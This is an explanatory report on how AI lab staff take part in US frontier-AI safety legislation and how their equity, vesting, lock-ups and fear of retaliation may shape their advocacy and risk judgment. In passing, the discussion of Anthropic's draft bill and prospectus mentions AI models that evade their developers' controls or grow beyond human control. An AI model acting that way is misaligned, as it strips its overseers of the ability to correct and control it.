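# How AI lab staff influence safety legislation, and how their stake in deployment shapes their advocacy

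## Lab staff, their employers and the AI safety bills they dispute

People who work at AI companies take part in making the laws that would govern their employers. They advise legislators, sign public letters, give money to candidates, argue with their managers, report wrongdoing and sometimes resign in public. These companies, usually called labs, develop the most capable general AI models, known as frontier models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Most of the disputed laws would put duties on labs around deployment, which means releasing a model for use by customers or within the company.

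AI lab staff sometimes disagree with their employers about safety legislation. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test whether those models could help someone cause mass casualties or attack public infrastructure. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying it would slow innovation, while around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. Newsom vetoed the bill that month.

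The figure of 120 combines current and former employees of four companies, and not every current employee among the supporters was contradicting their employer. Google and Meta had written to lawmakers against the bill, but Anthropic had offered to support it if the legislature made certain amendments, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reported in August. An OpenAI engineer who signed openly disagreed with the company, while an Anthropic engineer who signed perhaps supported the bill only slightly more than Anthropic did.

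### Who speaks, and for whom

Four groups of people speak with a lab's name attached, and the name means something different in each case.

Executives decide what their company asks for, but they also act on their own account. When Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers in September 2026 that OpenAI supported parts of a federal bill on independent audits, he was announcing company policy, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported it as such. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally helps to fund Leading the Future, the biggest AI super PAC (a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, the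 main rival of Leading the Future. Both contributions count as "AI money", although only Anthropic's was a company decision.

Policy and lobbying staff draft letters, meet legislators and answer critics. In October 2026, Anthony Cimino, who leads federal affairs at Anthropic, defended a draft bill under his own name but wrote as "we" on the company's behalf. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reprinted his statement interspersed with hostile commentary. What such staff write is good evidence of what the company wants but poor evidence of what they believe, since the company pays them to argue for its position.

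Researchers and engineers mostly speak for themselves, when they speak at all, and cannot commit their employer to anything. They know the models and how carefully their colleagues test them better than almost any outsider, but they have no special knowledge of how courts will apply a statute.

Former staff also advocate for regulation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, supported SB 1047 and told the news outlet CalMatters, in remarks that The Markup published, that he did not think OpenAI "should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately". Two years later, when he was at the AI Futures Project, he signed a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by the government. People who have left no longer need their employer's goodwill, but they may still own its shares,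 and some have moved to organisations whose purpose is to get AI regulated. Former staff of one lab may also work at another. Axios listed Jan Leike, a supporter of SB 1047, as a former OpenAI team leader when he was already working at Anthropic.

A legislator who treats lab staff and their employers as one group may mistake a company's letter for the technical judgment of its scientists. Meta's letter to SB 1047's author, for example, came from its deputy chief privacy officer. It states Meta's position but doesn't show how many of the company's researchers agreed. The legislator may also take a staff letter as a sign that the company would accept the bill, which would have been false in OpenAI's case.

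Staff who speak in public are not a representative sample of all staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a lab's staff favour a bill, and that one in ten supporters says so publicly but only one in a hundred opponents does. For every thousand employees, the public hears from 30 supporters and 7 opponents, and concludes that 81% of staff are in favour. It would hear the same proportions from a lab where 81% of staff did favour the bill and both sides were equally likely to speak. This gap between public statements and staff opinion is a selection effect, a difference that arises from who joins, stays or speaks.

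It is hard to say whether letters signed by lab employees overstate or understate staff support for a bill. Employees who agree with their company's opposition have little reason to write a letter, because the lobbyists are already making their case. That would make supporters look more numerous than they are. But employees who disagree with the company risk their standing by saying so, and some who favour a bill will keep quiet. An anonymous poll of all staff could separate these two effects, which a list of signatures cannot do.

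### The bills

Scott Wiener, then a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its testing duties covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train or exceeded a threshold of computing power. A developer who lied to the state about a model's design or testing would have committed perjury. Opponents, including more than 130 startup founders, said that compliance costs would hurt small firms and that developers would stop releasing models as free, open software because they feared being held responsible for what others did with them. Supporters replied that nearly all startups fell outside the threshold. Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, thought the real worry was liability, which the software industry was not used to.

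After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a second bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. The legislature passed it and Newsom signed it in September 2025. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, large developers must publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets blacked out, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who reveal critical risks, but it creates no new liability for harm. The legislation had thus shifted from making labs test their models to making them disclose what they do, and the labs had already voluntarily promised much of what SB 53 requires.

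New York's RAISE Act, by Assemblyman Alex Bores, likewise makes frontier labs publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 Mondaq article, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315. Two other California bills, both from 2025, concern who would check the labs. The first version of SB 813 let state-approved private bodies certify a developer's models and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors.

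How long the state laws last depends on preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. The order is not a statute, and whether it can displace state law is disputed. Pressure from the White House can still affect state bills. In 2026 a Utah bill on frontier models died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

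| Proposal | Date | Core duty, and labs' positions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 2024 | Test the costliest models for catastrophic uses. OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic for it if amended | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California | 2025 | Publish safety protocols, report critical incidents. Anthropic for it | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | 2025 | Publish safety protocols, disclose breaches | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
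| SB 315, Illinois | 2026 | Safety duties for frontier developers | Law |
| Ban on state AI laws, federal | 2025 | No new duty; ten years of preemption | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | July 2026 | Risk plans, independent audits, incident reports; preemption on the same subjects. OpenAI for parts of it | Not passed; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft, federal | October 2026 | Outside evaluation; a court may block a model in narrow cases; preemption of some state laws | Anthropic promised a revision |

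The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft included a three-year suspension of state laws on how developers build models, which drew more opposition than any other provision, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The two representatives split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on larger companies. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", a power highlighted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). In return, section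 9(b) would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what the state laws contain.

Anthropic's draft bill shows how hard it can be to infer a lab's motives from its proposals. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's, although Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority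 unless Congress passed a strong law.

Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and that business interests had won out over concern for safety. Cimino's explanation was that some members of Congress will not vote for a safety law that leaves the states unconstrained, so a company that wants any law must offer them something. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but still weaker than the House bill. The comparison with the FRONTIER Act seems to favour the critics on substance, but it is weak evidence of motive, since a company protecting its revenue might well write the same clause as one guessing at what can pass. Within days, Anthropic said it would revise the text, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked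 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The midterm elections of 3 November then changed the prospects of all the federal proposals. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to 173 and took the Senate 56 to 44. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in Congress. Bores had lost his primary after a group affiliated with Leading the Future spent millions against him. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him.

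Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, described the states as filling the gap. Bills that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished lapse in early January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A Republican president can then veto whatever the new majority passes. For now, the binding US rules made specifically for frontier labs are state rules.

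### From a stake to a statute

An employee's interests can affect the wording of a law only through several steps. The employee's stake is whatever they gain or lose when someone speeds up, slows or restricts deployment. For most lab staff, this includes equity, which is shares in the employer, or rights to them, given as pay. Equity usually vests, meaning that the shares become the employee's own on a schedule, and people who leave early normally lose the rest. This stake may influence an employee's judgment of how dangerous the models are and whether a given bill would help. That judgment can affect the law only if the employee acts on it, such as by adding a signature, donating, talking to a manager or becoming a whistleblower, an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. Even then, the law often doesn't change.

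In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter calling for better protection of AI whistleblowers. Shortly afterwards a California Assembly committee recommended widening the whistleblower protections in SB 1047. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she helped to add them because insiders had reported feeling muzzled. It is less clear how much the letter itself contributed, because, as The Markup noted, the press exposed OpenAI's exit agreements and the company disbanded a safety committee in the same period. The governor later vetoed the whole bill, including the added protections.

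The earlier steps are much harder to observe, and a stake in deployment does not always give staff a reason to favour faster release. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, Crowell & Moring report. An engineer with valuable shares has a financial interest in the release of the next model, but under such a law she might also risk prison if the company released it carelessly.

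## What staff gain or lose when AI systems are deployed

Most lab staff receive both salary and equity, and the equity is often the larger part. The split is easiest to see at OpenAI's British subsidiary, which has to file public accounts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff that year. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, a digest of a Guardian report, puts salaries at £87 million and shares at £168 million. That averages nearly £800,000 in salary and about £1.5 million in shares per employee.

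### Stock pay, vesting and tender offers

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, the Wall Street Journal found. Total stock pay could equal 46% of the company's revenue that year, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. Big technology companies that went public in the past 25 years typically spent about 6% of revenue on stock pay the year before. The Journal put OpenAI's average at more than seven times that of Google in 2003, which Fortune (2026) considers the nearest precedent. NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* puts it at about 4.5 times Google's after inflation.

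The median OpenAI employee probably received well under the average of $1.5 million, because very large awards to some staff pull the average up. After Meta hired away more than 20 OpenAI staff in 2025, OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-off bonuses, a few of them worth millions. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the most sought-after researchers across the industry won packages worth hundreds of millions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, holds no equity in the company and draws a salary of $76,000, so any gain he makes from deployment would not come from OpenAI shares of his own.

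Anthropic's figures are harder to compare. It recorded $1.2 billion of stock pay in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. These sums leave out restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises of shares once an employee has met certain conditions. Anthropic's RSUs required a period of service, four years for most awards, and a public offering. The company did not record their cost while the offering was uncertain. By the end of June it had $26.8 billion of stock pay still to record, nearly all of it for RSUs. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff in September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so this comes to about $5 million per employee. That is only a rough guide to what staff own, because people other than employees hold some of the awards and the accounts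 use the shares' value on the grant date, which for older grants was far below the listing price.

Vesting determines how much an employee can lose by leaving. With a hypothetical $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, someone who leaves after eighteen months keeps $1.5 million and forfeits $2.5 million. Employers usually make new grants over time, so even long-serving staff have some unvested equity. Some people leave anyway, as Jacob Coxon did when he quit Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of even their vested equity.

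Until Anthropic went public, its RSUs also gave staff a stake in when it did so. The units paid nothing before then, however long someone had worked there, so a law or scandal that delayed the listing would have delayed the payout for everyone who held them.

Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff usually do so through a tender offer, an organised sale of some of their shares to investors. Anthropic arranged buybacks and staff sales worth billions of dollars while it was private, and OpenAI's programmes were larger still, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). An employee who has sold half her shares stands to gain or lose half as much from the next bill. But the company usually decides when to hold a sale and who may take part, which gives staff a reason to stay on good terms with it. Google and Meta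 are already publicly traded, so their staff don't depend on such sales, and their share prices depend on much besides AI.

### The public offerings

Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to about $350 billion in November, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025), and had reached $965 billion by the end of May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Investors paid the equivalent of $5.61 for an Anthropic share in early 2025 and $83 at the listing, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report. At those prices, $500,000 of shares from early 2025 would have been worth about $7.4 million in November 2026.

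Anthropic went public on Nasdaq on 19 November, after submitting a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and publicly filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that the offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares it has promised but not yet issued. The shares closed 17.1% above the issue price on the first day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* (2026), but five days later they had fallen as low as $80.

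Staff can't simply cash in. A lock-up is an agreement not to sell for a fixed period after an offering, which stops insiders from selling all at once and pushing down the price, as Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages:

| Who | When they may sell |
|---|---|
| Employees | 10% of their shares on the first day; another 35% after the first quarterly results |
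| Outside holders of less than 0.5% | In steps from 15 December 2026 |
| The seven co-founders | Most of their stock only after 365 days |

The largest single release, about 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter 2027 results, or on 17 May 2027 at the latest. So in December 2026 Anthropic's staff still hold at least 90% of the shares they had at listing. The value of many of those shares to staff will still depend on the market price in the months when the new Congress takes up AI bills again.

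After the early windows, most staff may sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US regulators require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic asks many employees to wait 60. These rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but they also mean that an engineer deciding whether to report a serious flaw in a model cannot quickly sell her shares first, so she would bear any fall in price that her report caused.

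OpenAI is still private, so its staff can sell their shares only when the company lets them. It submitted a confidential draft IPO filing in June, a week after Anthropic, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. When asked in November whether the company would be ready to list in 2027, Greg Brockman said "I think so. Yes," Perez (2026) reports in *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*. A recent private round valued OpenAI at $1.3 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*. The company wants a financial cushion in case the listing is delayed, TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026) reports.

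### Stakes other than pay

Releasing a model can help the careers of the staff who built it, because they can point to a system that millions of people use, whereas few outsiders hear of one that the company held back. But researchers can also gain standing among their peers by favouring restraint. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers who criticise their companies openly, and an OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to embrace regulation if they want to keep such people. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that the staff who fund political campaigns have skills that are hard to replace, and presumably secure jobs. Job security has limits, though. OpenAI dismissed three employees at the start of October 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information.

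Researchers also need computing power that hardly anyone outside the labs can afford. Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. A scientist who leaves may find another well-paid job and still be unable to run the experiments she cares about. Since sales help pay for the machines, a long ban on deployment could shrink a researcher's budget even if she owned no shares. A short delay probably wouldn't have this effect, at least at Anthropic, which had $112 billion in cash at the end of June.

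Some staff also care about deployment because they believe in the company's mission. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and some of its staff joined because they think a careful lab should be among the leaders. Someone with that view will welcome a rule that slows every lab but fear one that slows only their own. On thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic takes the same position and would accept outside evaluators even if other labs did not, but would slow its progress only if the whole industry did. A shareholder with no interest in safety would prefer the same arrangement, so it is hard to tell conviction from self-interest by looking at which policies someone supports.

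Safety researchers can gain professionally from regulation. A law that requires risk plans and outside audits creates jobs for people who can write the plans and carry out the audits, and it gives safety teams a stronger claim on the company's budget. But researchers who hold equity in their company may also lose money if stricter rules lower the value of their shares. For example, when OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a senior post concerned with AI risk, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity.

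Giving shares away complicates the stake staff have in deployment but doesn't remove it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, that staff had pledged shares worth billions, and that the company would match those staff donations. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes the coming windfall for charities and its cost to the other shareholders. Pledging also brings influence within the company. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which give them votes on a few matters but no money, and thezvi reports that these votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares each employee has pledged.

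Suppose an employee with $5 million in shares has pledged $4 million of it, and her employer matches the pledge share for share. If a law cuts the share price by 5%, she loses $50,000 and her chosen causes lose $400,000. If one of those causes is campaigning for AI regulation, she has reasons to want the company both to prosper and to be restrained. A donor may find it easier to defend a high share price than someone who plans to buy a house with the money would, because the gain goes to other people.

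Staff would also suffer in any catastrophe their systems caused, and owning shares would not protect them. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that AI could lead to new biological weapons and could develop beyond people's ability to understand and control it. But an employee with a large equity grant gains far more from deployment than an ordinary member of the public does, while facing about the same risk to her life.

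### Regulation can also raise the value of a lab

People who own part of a lab presumably lose from regulation. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) gives the usual reason: federal requirements could reduce profits by slowing model releases or forcing companies to change how their products perform.

A delay alone may cost an AI company little relative to its valuation. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day. If a new model would add 10% to this and a safety review delayed it by 30 days, the company would lose about $550 million in sales, which is less than 0.04% of its $1.5 trillion valuation. To cut that valuation by 5%, or $75 billion, a rule would have to do lasting damage, for instance by banning a profitable use or letting a competitor it doesn't cover take the lead.

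A rule can also make a lab more valuable. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company may gain from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs more. Suppose a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. That is about 0.06% of revenue for a company earning $33 billion a year, about Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026, but 40% for a developer earning $50 million.

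This simple version of the argument applies less well to most current bills than opponents often suggest, because those bills exempt small developers. Regulation could still protect the large labs in other ways. Hindustan Times reports that many of the labs' heaviest users have begun to switch to cheaper models. A law that made it legally risky to publish a powerful open model would remove some of that competition. A single federal standard might save the large labs the expense of dealing with many state laws. An accident at a careless company could bring harsh restrictions on the whole industry, so the owners of a careful company might gain from rules that bind both.

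A bill's effect on staff equity depends on the particular clause and may differ between two labs. Signing a letter for regulation or opposing a bill therefore doesn't show whether an engineer is acting in her financial interest, since the legislation could raise or lower the value of her shares.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

A simple formula helps to compare these stakes. For a member of staff deciding whether to advocate a law, the net private value of doing so is

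*q*(*B* − *E* × *d*) + *s* − *r*

The chance that her act changes the law is *q*, her benefit from the law is *B*, the equity she holds is *E*, and the share of its value that the law would destroy is *d*. The satisfaction and standing she gains from speaking are *s*, and the expected harm from retaliation is *r*. The law's effects are multiplied by *q* because they count only if her act changes the law. She gets *s* and risks *r* whether or not it does.

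An engineer who holds $5 million in equity would lose $250,000 if a safety law reduced its value by 5%. If her public support had a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether the law passed, supporting it would add only $25 to her expected loss. If her support also carried a 2% risk that the company would dismiss her and she would forfeit $2 million in unvested equity, the expected cost of that risk would be $40,000, or 1,600 times as much.

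With these numbers, fear of dismissal matters far more to her than the law's effect on her shares. The two would be equal only if she had a 16% chance of deciding the law by herself. If the numbers are roughly right, protecting staff from retaliation would do more to free them to speak than asking them to sell their shares. Retaliation would also do much less harm to a star researcher whom a rival lab would compensate for lost equity than to a recent hire whose visa depends on the job.

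Financial stakes barely affect the engineer's choice, but they could easily decide that of an executive with far more shares. Suppose a founder holds $1 billion in shares, has a 5% chance of swinging the law and runs no risk of dismissal. With the same 5% fall in value, her expected loss on the shares is $2.5 million.

The formula also helps explain why self-interest alone rarely leads anyone to speak. If the law would reduce the engineer's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and she values her life at $10 million, her benefit is $10,000. Multiplied by *q*, that is worth one dollar. For the law's effects alone to justify a $40,000 risk, *B* would have to be about $400 million. She could reach that figure only by counting the benefit to a great many other people. Otherwise she speaks because of *s*, the value she places on a clear conscience or the respect of colleagues.

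The formula leaves out a good deal. Staff who support their employer's position may be promoted rather than punished, so *r* can be negative for them. The formula also treats a lost dollar as equally painful to everyone, but someone whose entire savings are in one company may worry about its shares more than this would predict. Those worries may have little to do with legislation. Anthropic's share price fell by nearly 18% between its first close and its low on 24 November, so an engineer who held $5 million in shares at the first close would have lost about $900,000.

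The most serious omission is bias in estimating *B*. The formula treats the benefit of the law as known, but the engineer has to estimate it, and her shares may affect her estimate. If they incline her to think the models are safe, she will set *B* too low and honestly conclude that the law is not worth supporting. The tiny value of *q* shrinks her financial reward for acting, but not her wish to believe that her employer and her savings are doing no harm. The $25 is therefore a fair measure of how little she gains by staying silent to protect her shares, but it doesn't measure how much those shares may have shaped her opinion.

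### Why staff act together

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a law makes everyone safer, staff who kept quiet benefit as much as those who risked speaking up for it. Each person does best by leaving the work to others, so it may not get done. Olson thought that large groups overcome this only through compulsion or selective incentives, meaning rewards and penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Small groups find it easier, because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and the others notice who isn't contributing.

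A joint letter changes two terms in the formula. It raises *q*, since legislators can ignore one engineer more easily than a thousand. It lowers *r*, because a lab cannot dismiss a large part of a workforce that it struggled to recruit. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition in 2026 for "pacing the frontier", according to Curi. Assume that a letter with 1,000 signatures has a 2% chance of changing a law, and that the company would dismiss five signatories as a warning:

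| Assumed numbers | Engineer alone | Engineer among 1,000 signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of changing the law | 1 in 10,000 | 2%, for the whole letter |
| Expected loss on $5 million of shares | $25 | $5,000 |
| Risk of losing $2 million unvested | 2% | 0.5% |
| Expected cost of retaliation | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Benefit needed to justify acting, leaving out *s* | About $400 million | $750,000 |

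Acting together makes advocacy much easier for staff. It also makes their equity matter more, because a letter with a real chance of changing the law could also affect the share price. Staff might hesitate to sign a petition that is likely to succeed, even if they would sign a hopeless one without thinking about their shares.

The comparison overstates each person's incentive to sign, because the 2% is the combined effect of all 1,000 signatures and removing any one would change little. If each signature contributes equally, it raises the chance of success by 1 in 50,000, so someone who stands to gain $750,000 has an expected gain of $15 from signing. This is Olson's problem again, and the protection of signing in a large group doesn't solve it. Organisers can help by promising to publish nothing until enough people have signed, so that nobody is exposed in a small group. Selective incentives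 also matter, since colleagues may admire those who signed and ask the others why they didn't.

The labs themselves seldom have this difficulty. A company with a third of the market would get roughly a third of the industry's gain from a favourable law, which may be enough to pay for lobbyists even if its competitors contribute nothing.

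## Whether a financial stake changes judgment about risk

An engineer at an AI lab gains very little money by keeping quiet about a safety law, but her shares could still affect how dangerous she thinks the models are. If they did, she would mislead a legislator without meaning to. It is hard to tell whether this happens, because at least two other processes would produce the same pattern of opinions.

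### Three explanations for one pattern

Suppose staff with large shareholdings say they are less worried about AI than people with the same training who own no shares. They may privately be as worried as anyone else but say otherwise to protect their money or their jobs.

Lab staff with a financial stake may also believe what they say about risk. People who want a conclusion to be true tend to accept evidence for it readily and look for faults in evidence against it, mostly without noticing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

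Selection effects could make large shareholdings and calm opinions about AI risk go together even if owning shares changes nobody's mind. People who think AI is too dangerous to build may never apply to a lab, or may leave early. Those who stay longest own the most shares, because equity vests over time.

The explanations make different predictions about a person who sells her shares or leaves:

| Explanation | After selling shares | After leaving the company |
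|---|---|---|
| Deliberate self-interest | Private opinion stays the same; public statements may become franker if her job is safe | Public statements change quickly, unless a contract or remaining shares hold her back |
| Unconscious bias | Private opinion shifts, perhaps slowly, and less if loyalty rather than money causes the bias | Private opinion shifts further as her colleagues and loyalties change |
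| Selection effects | No change | No change, because she already disagreed before she left |

A researcher resigning and then criticising her former employer is consistent with every row of the table. She may be saying what she always thought, she may now see the evidence differently, or she may have left because she disagreed. Public criticism by former staff is therefore, on its own, weak evidence of how holding shares affects judgment.

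How a legislator can get honest advice depends on which explanation is right. If staff are hiding their real opinions, a promise of anonymity should get them to share those opinions. Anonymity would not correct unconscious bias, because people would give the same answer in private. If the cause is selection in who joins and stays at labs, the legislator has to ask people who never joined a lab or who have left one.

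### Experiments on biased judgment

Researchers can rule out selection by randomly assigning people to interests. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which pairs of students read the same file on a Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before trying to negotiate a settlement, they each guessed what a judge would award and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 more than the defendants'.

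A later version of the experiment varied when the students learned which side they were on. When they knew before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. The facts and the money at stake were the same, so much of the bias must have arisen while the students were reading. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute it to people evaluating information selectively, and report a similar bias in how teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania judged fairness.

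Lab staff resemble the students who knew their side from the start, because they already work for the company when they read most of the evidence about its models. The comparison is imperfect, since the students had an opponent to beat and a researcher estimating a model's risk usually doesn't.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules offered no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those hired by the investor. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant. Neither age nor years of experience affected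 the results. The eight-percentage-point gap in approvals is fairly striking, because the auditors only read a line of text about who had hired them, never met a client and gained nothing by approving the accounts.

A second experiment separated what people said in public from what they believed. Half of the 112 paid volunteers acted as agents for someone buying or selling a company. After advising their clients, the agents privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. The sellers' agents put the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. If the agents had only been posturing for their clients, these private estimates should have been much closer together. The agents also underestimated how biased they were. Buyers'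 agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

The same experiment complicates the argument that equity biases judgment. Moore and colleagues paid some agents a fixed fee, paid others according to the sale price, and let a third group's clients reward them with future business. The pay scheme had no significant effect on private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, apparently because they were working for a client. This is weak evidence that money doesn't matter, since each combination of role and pay had only about nine agents. The stakes were also small. An $8 million change in the price moved an agent's pay by $4, and nobody has run the experiment with a stake such as $4 million of stock. But the result suggests that lab staff who own no shares could still favour their employer, and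 that a safety researcher whose job is to find dangers might lean towards finding them.

Payments to doctors provide real-world evidence on whether a financial stake changes judgment. *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (DeJong et al., 2016) compared the prescriptions of 279,669 US physicians with the payments that drug companies reported making to them. About 95% of the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal promoting a drug were more likely to prescribe it over alternatives in the same class, with odds 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant. The study doesn't prove that the meals changed what doctors prescribed, because sales representatives may prefer to feed doctors who already like their product.

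Another study of doctors is closer to the question of legislation. George Loewenstein and his colleagues found that doctors showed motivated bias when they assessed policies regulating their own conduct, and that financial planners showed a similar, stronger bias, Medical Xpress (2012) reported. Lab staff who comment on an AI bill are in much the same position. The finding concerns judgments about rules, though, and a person could be biased about those while estimating the danger quite accurately.

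A bias tends to last longer when events rarely correct it. A litigant eventually gets a ruling, and an auditor who approves bad accounts may face a lawsuit, but estimates of catastrophic risk from AI get almost no such feedback. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95% under the first estimate and 99.5% under the second. After five such years, someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should give the second only a 51% chance of being right. A researcher could therefore hold a biased estimate for a whole career. Staff get feedback within weeks or months on narrower predictions, such as whether the next model will pass a particular security test.

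The experiments make unconscious bias among lab staff quite likely. They can't establish how large it is, and they don't show that equity adds much to the effect of having the job.

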